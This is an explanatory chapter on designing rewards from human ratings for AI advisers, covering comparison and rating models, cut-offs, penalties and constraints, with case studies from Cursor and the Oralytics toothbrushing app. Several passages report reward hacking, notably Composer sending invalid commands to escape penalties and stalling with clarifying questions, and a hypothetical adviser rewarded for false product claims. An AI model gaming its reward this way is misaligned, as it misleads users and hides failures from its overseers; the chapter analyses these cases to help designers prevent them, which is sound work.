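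Assigning conversations to raters at random makes normalising much safer, because differences between raters' averages then mostly reflect the raters rather than the conversations they were given. This is practical with paid workers who rate hundreds of conversations. Most shoppers will rate only one, and subtracting a shopper's mean from their only rating always leaves zero.

Differences between raters can be large. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 crowdworkers judge the same 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and half rated it from 0 to 10. On average, a participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 58% of the others in the good-or-bad group and 84% in the numerical group. The second hundred clips repeated the first hundred, yet the average rating of 74 of the 90 changed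 by more than a small threshold (half a point on the numerical scale). A rater's average therefore needs updating over time, although an update can also hide a real change in the adviser.

### Fitting a classifier to thumbs

The conversions so far apply to conversations that someone has rated. To score new answers, developers fit a model to the ratings. With thumbs, the model can be a classifier that gives each answer x a score f(x) and turns it into a probability of a thumbs up:

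p = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x)))

Training adds a loss of −log p for each thumbs up and −log(1 − p) for each thumbs down, then adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. If 70 of 100 people like an answer, the best fit is p = 0.7, which corresponds to f = 0.85. (Companies also train such classifiers on reactions in live products, as a later section describes.)

The designer can use either p or f as the reward, but the two encourage different behavior. Raising approval from 50% to 59% or from 90% to 99% adds 0.09 to p, but the first improvement adds about 0.36 to f and the second adds about 2.4. An adviser rewarded with f therefore gains far more from winning over the last few doubters on an easy question than from improving its answers to a hard one. If the aim is to satisfy as many customers as possible, p is the better choice.

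Neither measures how strongly people feel. If everyone finds an answer mildly useful, p is 1. If 90% find another answer wonderful and 10% buy an unusable television because of it, p is 0.9. A designer who collects star ratings can create the same problem by using a cut-off to convert them into successes and failures, as the next section discusses.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Comparisons avoid the problem of generous and strict raters, because the same person judges both answers. For each comparison, training adds a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula:

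−log [1 / (1 + exp(R(rejected) − R(preferred)))]

The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer already leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. In the second case, training raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the other's much more strongly.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to every answer's score changes no prediction, so a score of zero has no meaning of its own. If both answers are bad, the rater can pick the less bad one or, if the interface allows, call them equal, but neither choice records that both were bad. Before training, Bansal and colleagues dropped the pairs that raters called equal, because a model can't learn from them with this loss.

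The gap between two scores also reflects how many raters agree, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Suppose 95% of raters prefer the tidier of two layouts, but only 60% prefer a true statement about resolution to a false one because the rest don't notice the error. The best-fitting gaps are ln(95/5), or about 2.9, for the layout and ln(60/40), or about 0.4, for the truth. An adviser that maximizes the score will choose the tidy layout over the true statement when it can't have both.

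### Fitting a reward model to ordered classes

Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" have an order but no obvious distances between them. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward model to such classes without first turning them into numbers. The model predicts a score for each item, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and boundaries divide this range into classes. If R is the predicted score and class i lies between the boundaries Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁, then

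P(class i) is proportional to exp(−k(R − Bᵢ)(R − Bᵢ₊₁))

The setting k is higher for raters whose labels are less noisy. The exponent is positive only when R lies inside the class, and it is largest when R is at the centre of the class.

Suppose a rater calls two of ten conversations bad, three neutral and five good. The software sorts the conversations by predicted score and puts one boundary between the second and third and the other between the fifth and sixth. If these boundaries fall at 0.2 and 0.6, and k = 10, a conversation with a predicted score of 0.5 has a 10% chance of being bad, 62% of being neutral and 28% of being good. If the rater called it good, the loss is −log 0.28, and training will adjust the model to raise the conversation's predicted score.

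The boundaries depend on how often the rater gives each rating, so a strict rater who rarely says "good" gets a narrower top class. This is another form of per-rater normalisation, and it can again make bad service look like strictness.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss pulls every item in a class towards the middle of that class, even though some good conversations are better than others. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), has no boundaries. It samples one item from each class, ranks the sample by predicted score and compares the ranks with the rater's classes. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is

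[(0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²] / 3 ≈ 0.67

A smoothed version of ranking lets training reduce this loss in small steps. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings have no noise and the model can represent the rater's true reward, the loss is smallest for exactly those reward functions that score every item above all items in lower classes. Many reward functions meet that condition, and the order of the classes doesn't determine which of them is right. Some make "good" barely better than "neutral", and others make it a hundred times better.

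Eight people tested R4 by rating clips of simulated robots, choosing how many rating classes to use. Seven rated an arm reaching for a target, and six rated a one-legged hopper. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each robot, then used those models to train robots. The hopper's average final return was 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the method of White and colleagues. The arm scored −28 and −45 respectively, where closer to zero is better. Both differences were statistically significant.

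The participants used between 4 and 12 classes, and some put only one clip in a class, so R4 worked even with quite messy ratings. But eight people is a small sample, and the task was much easier to judge than advice, because the instructions described good and bad behaviour and it is obvious when a robot falls over.

### What the person meant by the number

All of these conversions need an interpretation of the rating. A thumbs up might mean that things are likely to turn out well, that the adviser did better than usual, or that this was the right thing to say. Three early methods, from when a trainer would watch one agent and press buttons, each used one of these interpretations.

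TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats feedback as the worth of an action, including its later consequences. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Knox and Stone, 2011) argues that a person watching an agent already has its long-term effects in mind, so the feedback is closer to a Q-value than to the reward for one step. TAMER fits a function H(s,a) that predicts the feedback for each action in each state, and picks the action with the highest prediction without adding future rewards. Using the same feedback as r in the Q-learning update would count the future twice, once in the person's judgement and again in γ max Q(s′,a′).

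MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback also depends on the agent's past behaviour. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain squares, and gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50. Depending on the group, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in its first two runs, but it always behaved acceptably in the third. Average feedback for the same first step of the third run was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

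COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), their 2017 algorithm, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the *advantage*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual. In the shop with no 8K sets, suppose the honest answer is worth 0, the vague one −0.6 and the false one −0.9. If the adviser usually gives the false answer, the vague one has an advantage of 0.3 and deserves a thumbs up. If it usually gives the honest answer, the vague one has an advantage of −0.6 and deserves a thumbs down. COACH uses the feedback directly to make an action more or less likely, so zero feedback leaves the behaviour unchanged. This suits trainers who stop praising a habit once the agent has learned it. An algorithm that treats missing praise as a low score may unlearn the habit, and MacGlashan and colleagues report that this happened with a robot trained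 with TAMER.

Advise, which Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, treats feedback as a label that marks an action as right or wrong. Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, restate its rule as

P(action a) is proportional to [C / (1 − C)]^Δ

where C is the probability that the trainer labels an action correctly, and Δ is the number of "right" labels for the action minus the number of "wrong" ones. With C = 0.8, each extra "right" multiplies the weight of an action by 4. If the honest answer has Δ = 2, the vague one 0 and the false one −1, their weights are 16, 1 and 0.25, and their probabilities about 93%, 6% and 1%. Advise then multiplies these by the probabilities from an agent that learns from ordinary rewards.

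Erskine and colleagues extend the method to several trainers and estimate each trainer's C from the feedback. In tests with simulated trainers, this helped the agent cope with unreliable ones. With real shoppers it could backfire, because the one person who noticed a false claim might look unreliable next to nine who didn't.

How a company interprets ratings still matters when it combines old and new ones. If customers judge an adviser against what they are used to, four stars for this year's version may reflect better advice than four stars for last year's. The dog experiment suggests this could happen, though it involved a brief online game, not shopping.

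### Whether a finer scale helps

An eleven-point scale can carry more information than a thumbs up or down, but people may not use it consistently. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, participants who saw the same clip again gave it the same rating 76.3% of the time with two options and only 25.2% of the time with eleven. Counting ratings within two points as a match raised the second figure to 77.7%. Random choices would match 50% of the time with two options and fall within two points about 40% of the time with eleven, so the finer scale was noisy but still informative.

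To use that information, Yu and colleagues developed a correction called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which sorts a person's ratings into a positive and a negative group. It splits the first 20 ratings by whether they are above or below their average, then adds each later rating to whichever group makes the two distributions lie further apart. STEADY then replaces the rating with a plus or minus sign and a weight, which is larger for ratings further from the opposite group.

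The researchers trained one TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot, where returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on corrected numerical ratings scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good-or-bad feedback, and 5.12 higher than those trained on numerical ratings with 5 subtracted. The uncorrected ratings therefore did about 0.9 points worse than good-or-bad feedback, so the finer scale helped only after the correction. STEADY also assumes that each person has seen both good and bad behaviour, so it would still create a negative group for a customer who had received only good advice.

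Evidence on the best number of classes is inconsistent. In the paper by White and colleagues, one of the researchers rated a simulated running robot three times with each number of classes from two to eight, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. With simulated raters, more classes helped a walking robot but hurt a four-legged one. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried other training settings and got the opposite result for the four-legged robot, which scored about 478 with six classes and 149 with two when k = 1. They attribute earlier losses from adding classes to uneven data, since some classes receive very few ratings. These results don't support any particular number of stars for a shop, and the training settings may matter as much as the rating scale.

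Rating is quicker than comparing, at least for short videos. In a study by White and colleagues, 20 people made about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons per minute, although each comparison covers two clips. The ratings had only two classes, but they trained the robots about as well as comparisons did, or better.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

Bansal and colleagues checked 500 pairs of chatbot answers to see whether the higher-rated answer also won in a direct comparison, as it normally would if ratings and comparisons measured the same thing. The two methods disagreed on 58% of the pairs. Each method could favor the first answer, favor the second or rank them equal, so two answers rated 6 counted as a disagreement if people preferred one of them in the comparison. Even so, 58% is not far below the 67% expected if both methods gave one of the three results at random with equal probability.

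Some of this inconsistency comes from ordinary disagreement between people. Four people judged each pair, and the fourth agreed with the majority of the first three only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side chose "equal". But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, both rated and compared the answers, and its ratings conflicted with its comparisons on 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs, so differences between raters can't fully explain the inconsistency. The answers in inconsistent pairs also tended to be closer in quality. In some cases people gave higher ratings to answers with more detail but chose the more accurate answer when they saw the two side by side. If shoppers behave the same way, a comparison is more likely than a rating to expose a vague but impressive answer.

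The choice of method also affected which system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several answers from a chatbot. When people compared the picked answers with a reference system's, the comparison-trained model improved the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points, respectively. A designer who trains and tests with the same kind of feedback may overestimate the improvement.

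### What no conversion can restore

Suppose a true claim of 8K and a false one both get four stars when the chat ends. Any formula that uses only the stars gives both claims the same reward. A reward model also reads the conversation, but it learns to predict the stars, so with enough similar examples it will predict four for both.

Collecting more ratings removes random errors but not errors that raters share. Kharyal and colleagues show this for R4, which in effect fits each item's average rating. It can recover the right order from very noisy ratings as long as better items get higher ratings on average. If misled shoppers give the false answer more stars on average than the honest one, R4 and the other methods described here will learn to prefer the false answer.

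A better form can at least avoid recording "I don't know" as an opinion. Three stars may mean that the advice was mediocre or that the shopper can't judge it yet, and no later calculation can separate the two. Participants in the R4 study could skip a clip if they were unsure. A shop could add a "too early to tell" button and ask customers who pressed it for a rating after delivery.

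## Setting cut-offs and penalties

A designer can turn star ratings into successes and failures by setting a *cut-off*. A conversation earns 1 if its rating reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. The designer can also subtract a *penalty* for events they want less of, such as a one-star rating or a rejected suggestion.

### How a cut-off changes the goal

With a cut-off, the average reward is the share of ratings that reach it. Training therefore maximises the chance that a rating reaches the cut-off, and the answer with the best chance may not have the highest average rating.

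Take the shop with no 8K sets again, where the adviser can give the plain answer, the overstated one (a false claim of 8K) or the vague one. Suppose shoppers rate them as follows when the chat ends (all the figures are invented):

| Answer | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Overstated | 0% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Vague | 0% | 0% | 70% | 30% | 0% |

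The plain answer divides people. Half are grateful for it, and a fifth are annoyed enough to give one star. The vague answer annoys nobody and delights nobody. Which answer earns the highest reward depends on how the designer scores these ratings:

| Reward | Plain | Overstated | Vague | Favoured answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stars | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | Plain |
| Cut-off at 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Vague |
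| Cut-off at 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Overstated |
| Cut-off at 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | Plain |

Each answer wins under at least one cut-off, although the shoppers and their ratings are the same throughout.

On a scale from 1 to 5 stars, the average rating equals the sum of the shares of ratings that are at least 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 stars. For the plain answer, that is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 3.7. A designer who picks one cut-off keeps only one of these five numbers.

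The cut-off also affects which improvements the reward favours. Suppose one change to the adviser would move 20% of shoppers from one star to three, and another would move 5% from three stars to four. The first raises the average rating by 0.4 and the second by 0.05. With a cut-off at four stars, the first adds nothing to the reward and the second adds 0.05, so the adviser is trained to help shoppers just below the cut-off rather than the least satisfied ones.

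With a cut-off, the designer doesn't have to guess how much worse one star is than three. Cut-offs also suit pass-or-fail goals, such as whether the television has 8K, but a star rating given at the end of a chat isn't a pass-or-fail measurement.

### Adding a penalty for low ratings

With the cut-off at 4, the designer may notice that a fifth of shoppers give the overstated answer only two stars. An obvious response is to subtract a penalty P for every rating of two stars or fewer. The average rewards become:

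- plain: 0.6 − 0.2P
- overstated: 0.8 − 0.2P
- vague: 0.3

When P is above 2.5, the vague answer scores highest. The plain answer never scores highest, however large the penalty, because it gets low ratings just as often as the overstated one. Penalising low ratings favours answers that upset nobody, so it discourages giving bad news, which usually upsets some users.

Now suppose that nobody buys a set after the plain answer, 80% buy after the overstated one and 30% after the vague one. Every purchase in this shop scores −1, so the true utilities are 0, −0.8 and −0.3, and the plain answer is best. The average rating and the cut-off at 5 both select it, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If 10% of shoppers gave the plain answer three stars instead of five, its average would fall to 3.5 and the overstated answer would have the highest average.

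The designer can't tell from the ratings alone which scoring rule to trust. Before training on any of the rules, the designer could use a modest sample of conversations with known outcomes to check which rule's ranking of the answers matches their outcomes.

A penalty works much better when it targets the fault. If software compares the adviser's claims with the product sheet and deducts more than 0.2 for a false claim of 8K, the overstated answer's score drops below 0.6 and the plain answer wins, with the cut-off still at 4. This deduction is less than a tenth of the penalty that made the vague answer win.

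### When to speak and when to stay silent

Many advisers can also say nothing. A shopping assistant could wait for a question, and a program that suggests the next line of code could show no suggestion. The designer then has to decide how to score silence relative to a rejected suggestion.

Let an accepted suggestion earn a, a rejected one −b, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then speaking earns on average

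pa − (1 − p)b

This is positive when p(a + b) > b, so an adviser that maximises its reward should speak when

p > b / (a + b)

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of a to b. If they are equal, the adviser speaks when its advice has a better than even chance of being accepted. If b is nine times as large as a, it needs a 90% chance.

The zero for silence matters as much as the other two numbers. If silence earns c instead, the threshold becomes (b + c)/(a + b). A designer who scores silence the same as a rejection, with c = −b, gets a threshold of zero and an adviser that never stops talking. (A penalty for each turn of conversation can shift the threshold too, as the next section explains.)

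The code editor Cursor, for example, has a Tab feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) suppose that the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. They set the reward for an accepted suggestion at a = 0.75 and the penalty for a rejected one at b = 0.25, so a suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns an average reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

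The more usual method is a filter. According to the same article, an outside programmer found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor's developers guess that this score estimated the chance of acceptance. They preferred to train the suggestion model itself to withhold suggestions, because that model already has a detailed representation of the code.

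Cursor trained its Tab model with a policy-gradient method, which needs feedback on suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore had to release the new version to users and collect their reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of data.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 490 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model showed.

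These are a company's figures for its own product, and they don't show whether anyone wrote better code or finished sooner. The 25% threshold is only an illustration. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the length of a suggestion and the model's ability to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more there.

Length matters because a reward based on acceptance alone favours trivial suggestions. With Cursor's example numbers, a closing bracket that 95% of users accept earns an average of 0.70, while a whole function that 40% accept earns 0.15. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes how GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but came to think that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also optimises for the number of characters that users accept and keep. This is closer to measuring an outcome, because users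 often delete bad code a few minutes after accepting it.

The rule also treats p as fixed, but an adviser can often change it. In the shop with no 8K sets, a false claim that persuades 80% of shoppers earns an average of 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 under Cursor's example reward, while honest silence earns 0. The rule would work better if p were the chance that the purchase suits the shopper, rather than the chance that the shopper accepts it. If a suitable purchase scores 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the adviser should recommend a set only when it is more likely than not to suit the shopper. The algebra is the same, but the designer has to wait for the outcome or simulate it.

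### Agents that learn to avoid the penalty

A penalty encourages the agent to do better, but also to find situations where the penalty doesn't apply. Cursor ran into this when it applied similar training to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands for a user. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes two cases.

In the first case, the training software discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools, such as the one that reads files. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples.

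A discarded example earns a reward of zero, just as silence does under the rule above. Suppose a task has a 10% chance of success and the rewards are those in the Tab example. Trying the task earns 0.1 − 0.25 = −0.15 on average, so any way of getting a zero is better. Designers who delete faulty or incomplete conversations from their training data may unintentionally give the adviser the same way to avoid a penalty. For instance, an advice company might throw out all conversations in which the user left before rating.

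The second case is more relevant to advisers. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wanted Composer to ask such questions when a request was ambiguous. But because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became a worse option than editing, however many questions Composer had already asked, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The developers noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

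An adviser that helps users choose a television, and is penalized when they reject its recommendations, could do the same thing. It could ask about budget, then room size, then wall mounting, with each question looking sensible on its own, and never recommend anything.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on real users makes such tricks easier to catch than training in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will complain. They treat each trick as a bug report. Their argument seems right for faults the user can see, such as an agent that won't edit code. It is less reassuring for the overstated answer, because the shopper who believes it won't know to complain until the television arrives.

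### Penalties that price a real cost

The penalties so far are meant only to change the adviser's behaviour, so they have no correct size. A designer raises b if the adviser talks too much and lowers it if the adviser says too little. Some other penalties represent a loss that the user actually suffers, and the designer can set their size by measuring that loss.

Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, work out such a penalty for experts who make a judgement first and hear from an AI adviser afterwards, as some radiologists do. Advice can improve the expert's decision only if it contradicts it. But every contradiction takes the expert time to think through, even if the original decision turns out to be right. They call this cost α and add it to the expected loss whenever the adviser disagrees:

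expected loss = p × (loss if the expert follows the advice) + (1 − p) × (loss if the expert keeps the first decision) + α

Here p is the chance that the expert accepts the advice. If the adviser stays silent or agrees, the loss is that of the expert's own decision. The adviser speaks up only if doing so lowers the expected loss.

The rule is easy to derive for a choice between two options in which a wrong decision costs 1 and a right one costs 0. Let q be the chance that the advice is right. With only two options, advice that contradicts the expert is right exactly when the expert is wrong, so silence has an expected loss of q. Speaking has an expected loss of p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q + α. The first is larger than the second when

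p(2q − 1) > α

Suppose α = 0.1, meaning that ten contradictions count as much as one wrong decision. If the advice has an 80% chance of being right and the expert has a 50% chance of accepting it, the left side is 0.3 and the adviser should speak. If the expert has only a 10% chance of accepting it, the left side is 0.06 and the adviser should stay silent. The adviser should also stay silent when the advice has a 55% chance of being right, since the left side is only 0.05 even with a 50% chance of acceptance.

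Under Cursor's rule, a higher chance of acceptance always makes speaking more attractive, but here it does so only when the advice is more likely right than wrong. If q is below 0.5, 2q − 1 is negative, and a more persuasive adviser does more harm.

To use the rule, the designer has to estimate p for each expert. Wolczynski and colleagues propose a practice period with no real consequences, where experts record their decisions and confidence, then accept or reject advice. A model fitted to these records uses the expert's and the adviser's confidence to predict whether the expert will accept the advice. Their prototype, TeamRules, then searches for a set of simple if-then rules that minimises the total loss, and withholds any advice that isn't expected to reduce it.

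They tested the method on real data sets with simulated advice-taking, and report that it added more value than advisers trained only for accuracy. *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022), an earlier paper on the same method, includes a case where the best policy was to advise every time, because contradictions carried no penalty and the simulated expert always recognised good advice. TeamRules had to learn this from data, and in three of the data sets it did worse than a method that always gave advice.

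*Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which one system gave advice only when it was likely to help. People made significantly better decisions with this system than with advice that appeared every time, and they also responded more positively to its advice. A related model, in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023), gives the adviser an explicit "defer" action for saying nothing and accounts for how likely the person is to follow its advice.

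A shop could apply this to a customer who has already picked a television. The adviser would object only if it was probably right, the customer would probably listen, and the likely benefit justified the interruption. The burden of an interruption on a shopper is harder to measure than a radiologist's time, but it is still a matter of fact that the designer can try to estimate.

### A toothbrushing coach

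Health apps that send reminders have the same problem. A reminder may help today, but too many lead people to ignore the app. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, uses a learning algorithm to decide twice a day whether to send a message that encourages brushing. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how they built the algorithm's reward from cut-offs and penalties.

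An electric toothbrush with sensors supplies the basic score:

Q = min(seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure, 180)

The reward is Q minus a cost C. If the app sends no message, C is zero. If it sends one, C is the sum of two charges:

- 100 if the person has been brushing well, with a recent average above 111, and has received messages at more than about half of recent opportunities;
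- 100 if the person has received messages at more than about 80% of recent opportunities, however well they brush.

The averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days. The 111-second cut-off is the median brushing time in an earlier study, after the researchers capped times at 120 seconds. The team's specialists chose the other two cut-offs, reasoning that people who already brush well would lose patience sooner.

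Suppose someone averages 115 seconds and has recently received messages 60% of the time. They would score 115 today without a message and 125 with one. After the penalty, the reward is 125 − 100 = 25 for sending a message, compared with 115 for not sending one. A message would have to add more than 100 seconds to be worth sending, so the penalty is almost a ban. No penalty applies to someone in the same situation who averages 110 seconds.

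In practice the effect is less abrupt. The algorithm predicts rewards with a linear model, which can't represent a sudden jump, so it will tend to turn the penalty into a gradual bias against messaging people who brush well or have had many messages.

### Why the coach needs a cost term

Trella and colleagues use a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that chooses the action with the best immediate reward in the current situation. It resembles Q-learning without the term γ max Q(s′,a′), so it cannot learn that a message today may make next week's messages less effective. They chose it because each person provides only 140 decisions and brushing is erratic, which leaves too little data to estimate long-term effects. The cost C stands in for the missing term. Ideally, it would equal the future value expected after staying silent now minus the future value expected after sending the message.

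The team trains the algorithm on a reward that includes the penalty but judges it on brushing alone. This is a good habit for any designer who uses penalties, because otherwise an adviser can look better just by avoiding penalties the designer made up.

To choose the size of the two penalties, Trella and colleagues simulated trials with 72 users each. They varied how much too many messages weakened a user's response, and looked at both the average user and those who brushed worst. The algorithm with no penalties did worst in every version. The best penalty for messaging good brushers was zero when overuse did little damage, but larger penalties worked better when it did more. The team settled on 100 for both as a compromise, and *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) gives the same values.

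The simulation gives the penalty less support than it appears to, because the simulated users grew tired of messages at exactly the cut-offs that the penalty used. This made the simulation almost certain to favour the penalty. The brushing data behind the simulation also came from people who had received no messages, so the researchers had to assume how strongly users would respond to messages.

The real trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the algorithm had learned anything or had only followed random fluctuations. The researchers simulated the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The algorithm had learned that messages helped in the evening for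 people who brushed poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages didn't help in the morning for people who brushed almost ideally, had received several and had opened the app. A third apparent lesson was consistent with chance.

The algorithm's low estimate for good brushers may partly reflect a penalty, because the rewards it learned from included one for messaging people who brush well. The paper doesn't report whether the app improved brushing overall, as the researchers left that to a separate analysis.

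### A badly timed message

*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the trial, found a more basic problem. The app timed its messages by the brushing hours that participants gave at the start, and these never changed. Of the 1,808 half-days in which a participant both received a message and brushed, the brushing came first in 47.6%. A message that arrives after someone has brushed can't improve that session, so the trial's rewards would make messages in general look less useful than they could have been. Better timing might well have mattered more than the choice between a penalty of 50 and one of 100.

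If the designer penalises late messages, the app could avoid every penalty by sending its morning message at 4 a.m., hours before anyone wakes up. Gullapalli and colleagues instead measure *coverage*, which counts a message as well timed only if the person brushes after it and within a set number of hours. A message sent too early therefore does not count. They report that adapting the timing to each person's habits covers more brushing sessions than fixed timing, and they are now testing adaptive timing in a randomised trial.

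Oralytics measures the behaviour it is meant to change, but MiWaves, an app for people trying to cut down on cannabis, has to rely on a more distant proxy. *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2024) sets the reward at 0 when a user neither opens the app nor completes a check-in, and at 1 when the user skips the check-in but browses the app for more than ten seconds. This reward relies on the stated assumption that people who engage more with the app will use less cannabis. If that is wrong, no choice of cut-off will help. The ten-second rule also produces the same reward whether someone opens the app and forgets about it or reads it for fifteen minutes.

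### Constraints with an adjustable multiplier

Designers usually set a penalty's size by hand when it doesn't represent a measured loss. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) trained simulated robots to avoid side effects such as breaking a vase. The robots learned from human feedback which actions had side effects, but the researchers fixed the penalties at 5 for mild side effects and 10 for severe ones. If a person disapproved of an action without stating how bad it was, the software treated it as severe. In an adviser, the same rule would penalize a clumsy sentence as heavily as a false claim if users disapproved of both without stating how bad they were.

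A *constraint* lets the designer state a limit and leaves the size of the penalty to the algorithm. The designer might ask for the highest share of ratings at 4 stars or above, with false claims in no more than 1% of conversations. The algorithm then maximises

average reward − λ × (rate of false claims − 0.01)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is a penalty that changes during training. After each round, the algorithm adjusts it:

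λ ← max(0, λ + η × (rate of false claims − 0.01))

The penalty λ grows when false claims exceed the limit and shrinks, though never below zero, when they stay under it. The step size η controls how fast λ changes. Trella and colleagues cite 2018 work by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor as an example of penalising a reward to satisfy constraints.

Suppose the rating table's cut-off is 4 and η = 0.1. At first λ is 0, and the adviser gives the overstated answer every time because it earns 0.8. The rate of false claims is 100%, so λ rises by 0.099 in each round and reaches 0.297 after three. The overstated answer is now worth about 0.5 and the plain one 0.6, so the adviser switches to the plain answer. The designer did not need to work out beforehand that the penalty had to exceed 0.2.

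λ then falls by 0.001 a round. After about a hundred rounds it drops below 0.2, the adviser gives the overstated answer for one round, and λ jumps up again. False claims end up in about 1% of rounds, which is the limit set by the constraint. A real adviser changes more gradually, but the limit still applies to an average, so an algorithm may meet it by misleading the same small group of customers every time.

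A limit also helps shoppers only if it restricts the right thing. Suppose the designer instead requires that no more than 10% of ratings be two stars or lower. The plain and overstated answers both exceed that limit, so λ rises to about 2.5, where the overstated and vague answers earn the same reward. The adviser can meet the limit by giving each of these two answers half the time and never giving the plain one. The multiplier sets the penalty without the designer having to calculate it, but shoppers are no better off.

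Constraints suit cases in which the acceptable amount of harm is clearer than the right penalty for it. A shop may know that it can't tolerate more than a few false claims without knowing how many stars to deduct for each one. When the cost is measurable, as with an expert's time, a fixed penalty is simpler and makes better use of what the designer knows. If no available answer satisfies a constraint, λ keeps growing until the penalty outweighs the rest of the reward.

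### "Good enough" targets

Oralytics gives no credit for brushing beyond 180 seconds. Dentists recommend 120 seconds, and Trella and colleagues added the cap so that the algorithm wouldn't encourage people to brush too much. Should the designer of an adviser also stop giving extra reward for ratings above some level?

The argument for capping the reward above a certain rating comes from Goodhart's law. Once the advice is good, flattery may be the easiest remaining way to raise the rating. With a cap, a higher rating earns no extra reward, so the adviser has no incentive to flatter.

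An algorithm given a cut-off still maximises the share of ratings above it, rather than stopping at a "good enough" result. With the cut-off at 4, this leads to the overstated answer. Capping each rating moves the plain answer from first place to last. If five stars count as four, the averages in the rating table become 3.2 for the plain answer, 3.6 for the overstated one and 3.3 for the vague one, because the cap removes the credit the plain answer got from shoppers who strongly valued honesty.

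A target for the whole group of shoppers works better here. The designer could require at least 60% of ratings to reach four stars, then choose the passing answer with the fewest false claims. The plain answer passes with exactly 60% and the overstated one with 80%, while the vague one fails. The designer then checks the two passing answers against the product sheet and rejects the overstated one because it makes more false claims.

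The main objection is that a target by itself doesn't determine which passing answer the adviser gives. Without the check against the product sheet, the plain and overstated answers both pass equally well, and an adviser might settle on either. A target can also be so low that the adviser stops improving while customers still have good reasons to be dissatisfied. If the target is too high, only answers that put pleasing people above everything else will pass. At 70%, for example, only the overstated answer would pass.

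The designers of the toothbrushing reward had a dentists' recommendation to work from, but nobody has a comparable figure for stars. The level above which a higher rating no longer means better advice probably differs between products and customer groups, and it may fall during training as the adviser gets better at pleasing people. A designer can look for it by comparing ratings with later outcomes, such as whether customers who gave five stars kept their televisions more often than those who gave four.

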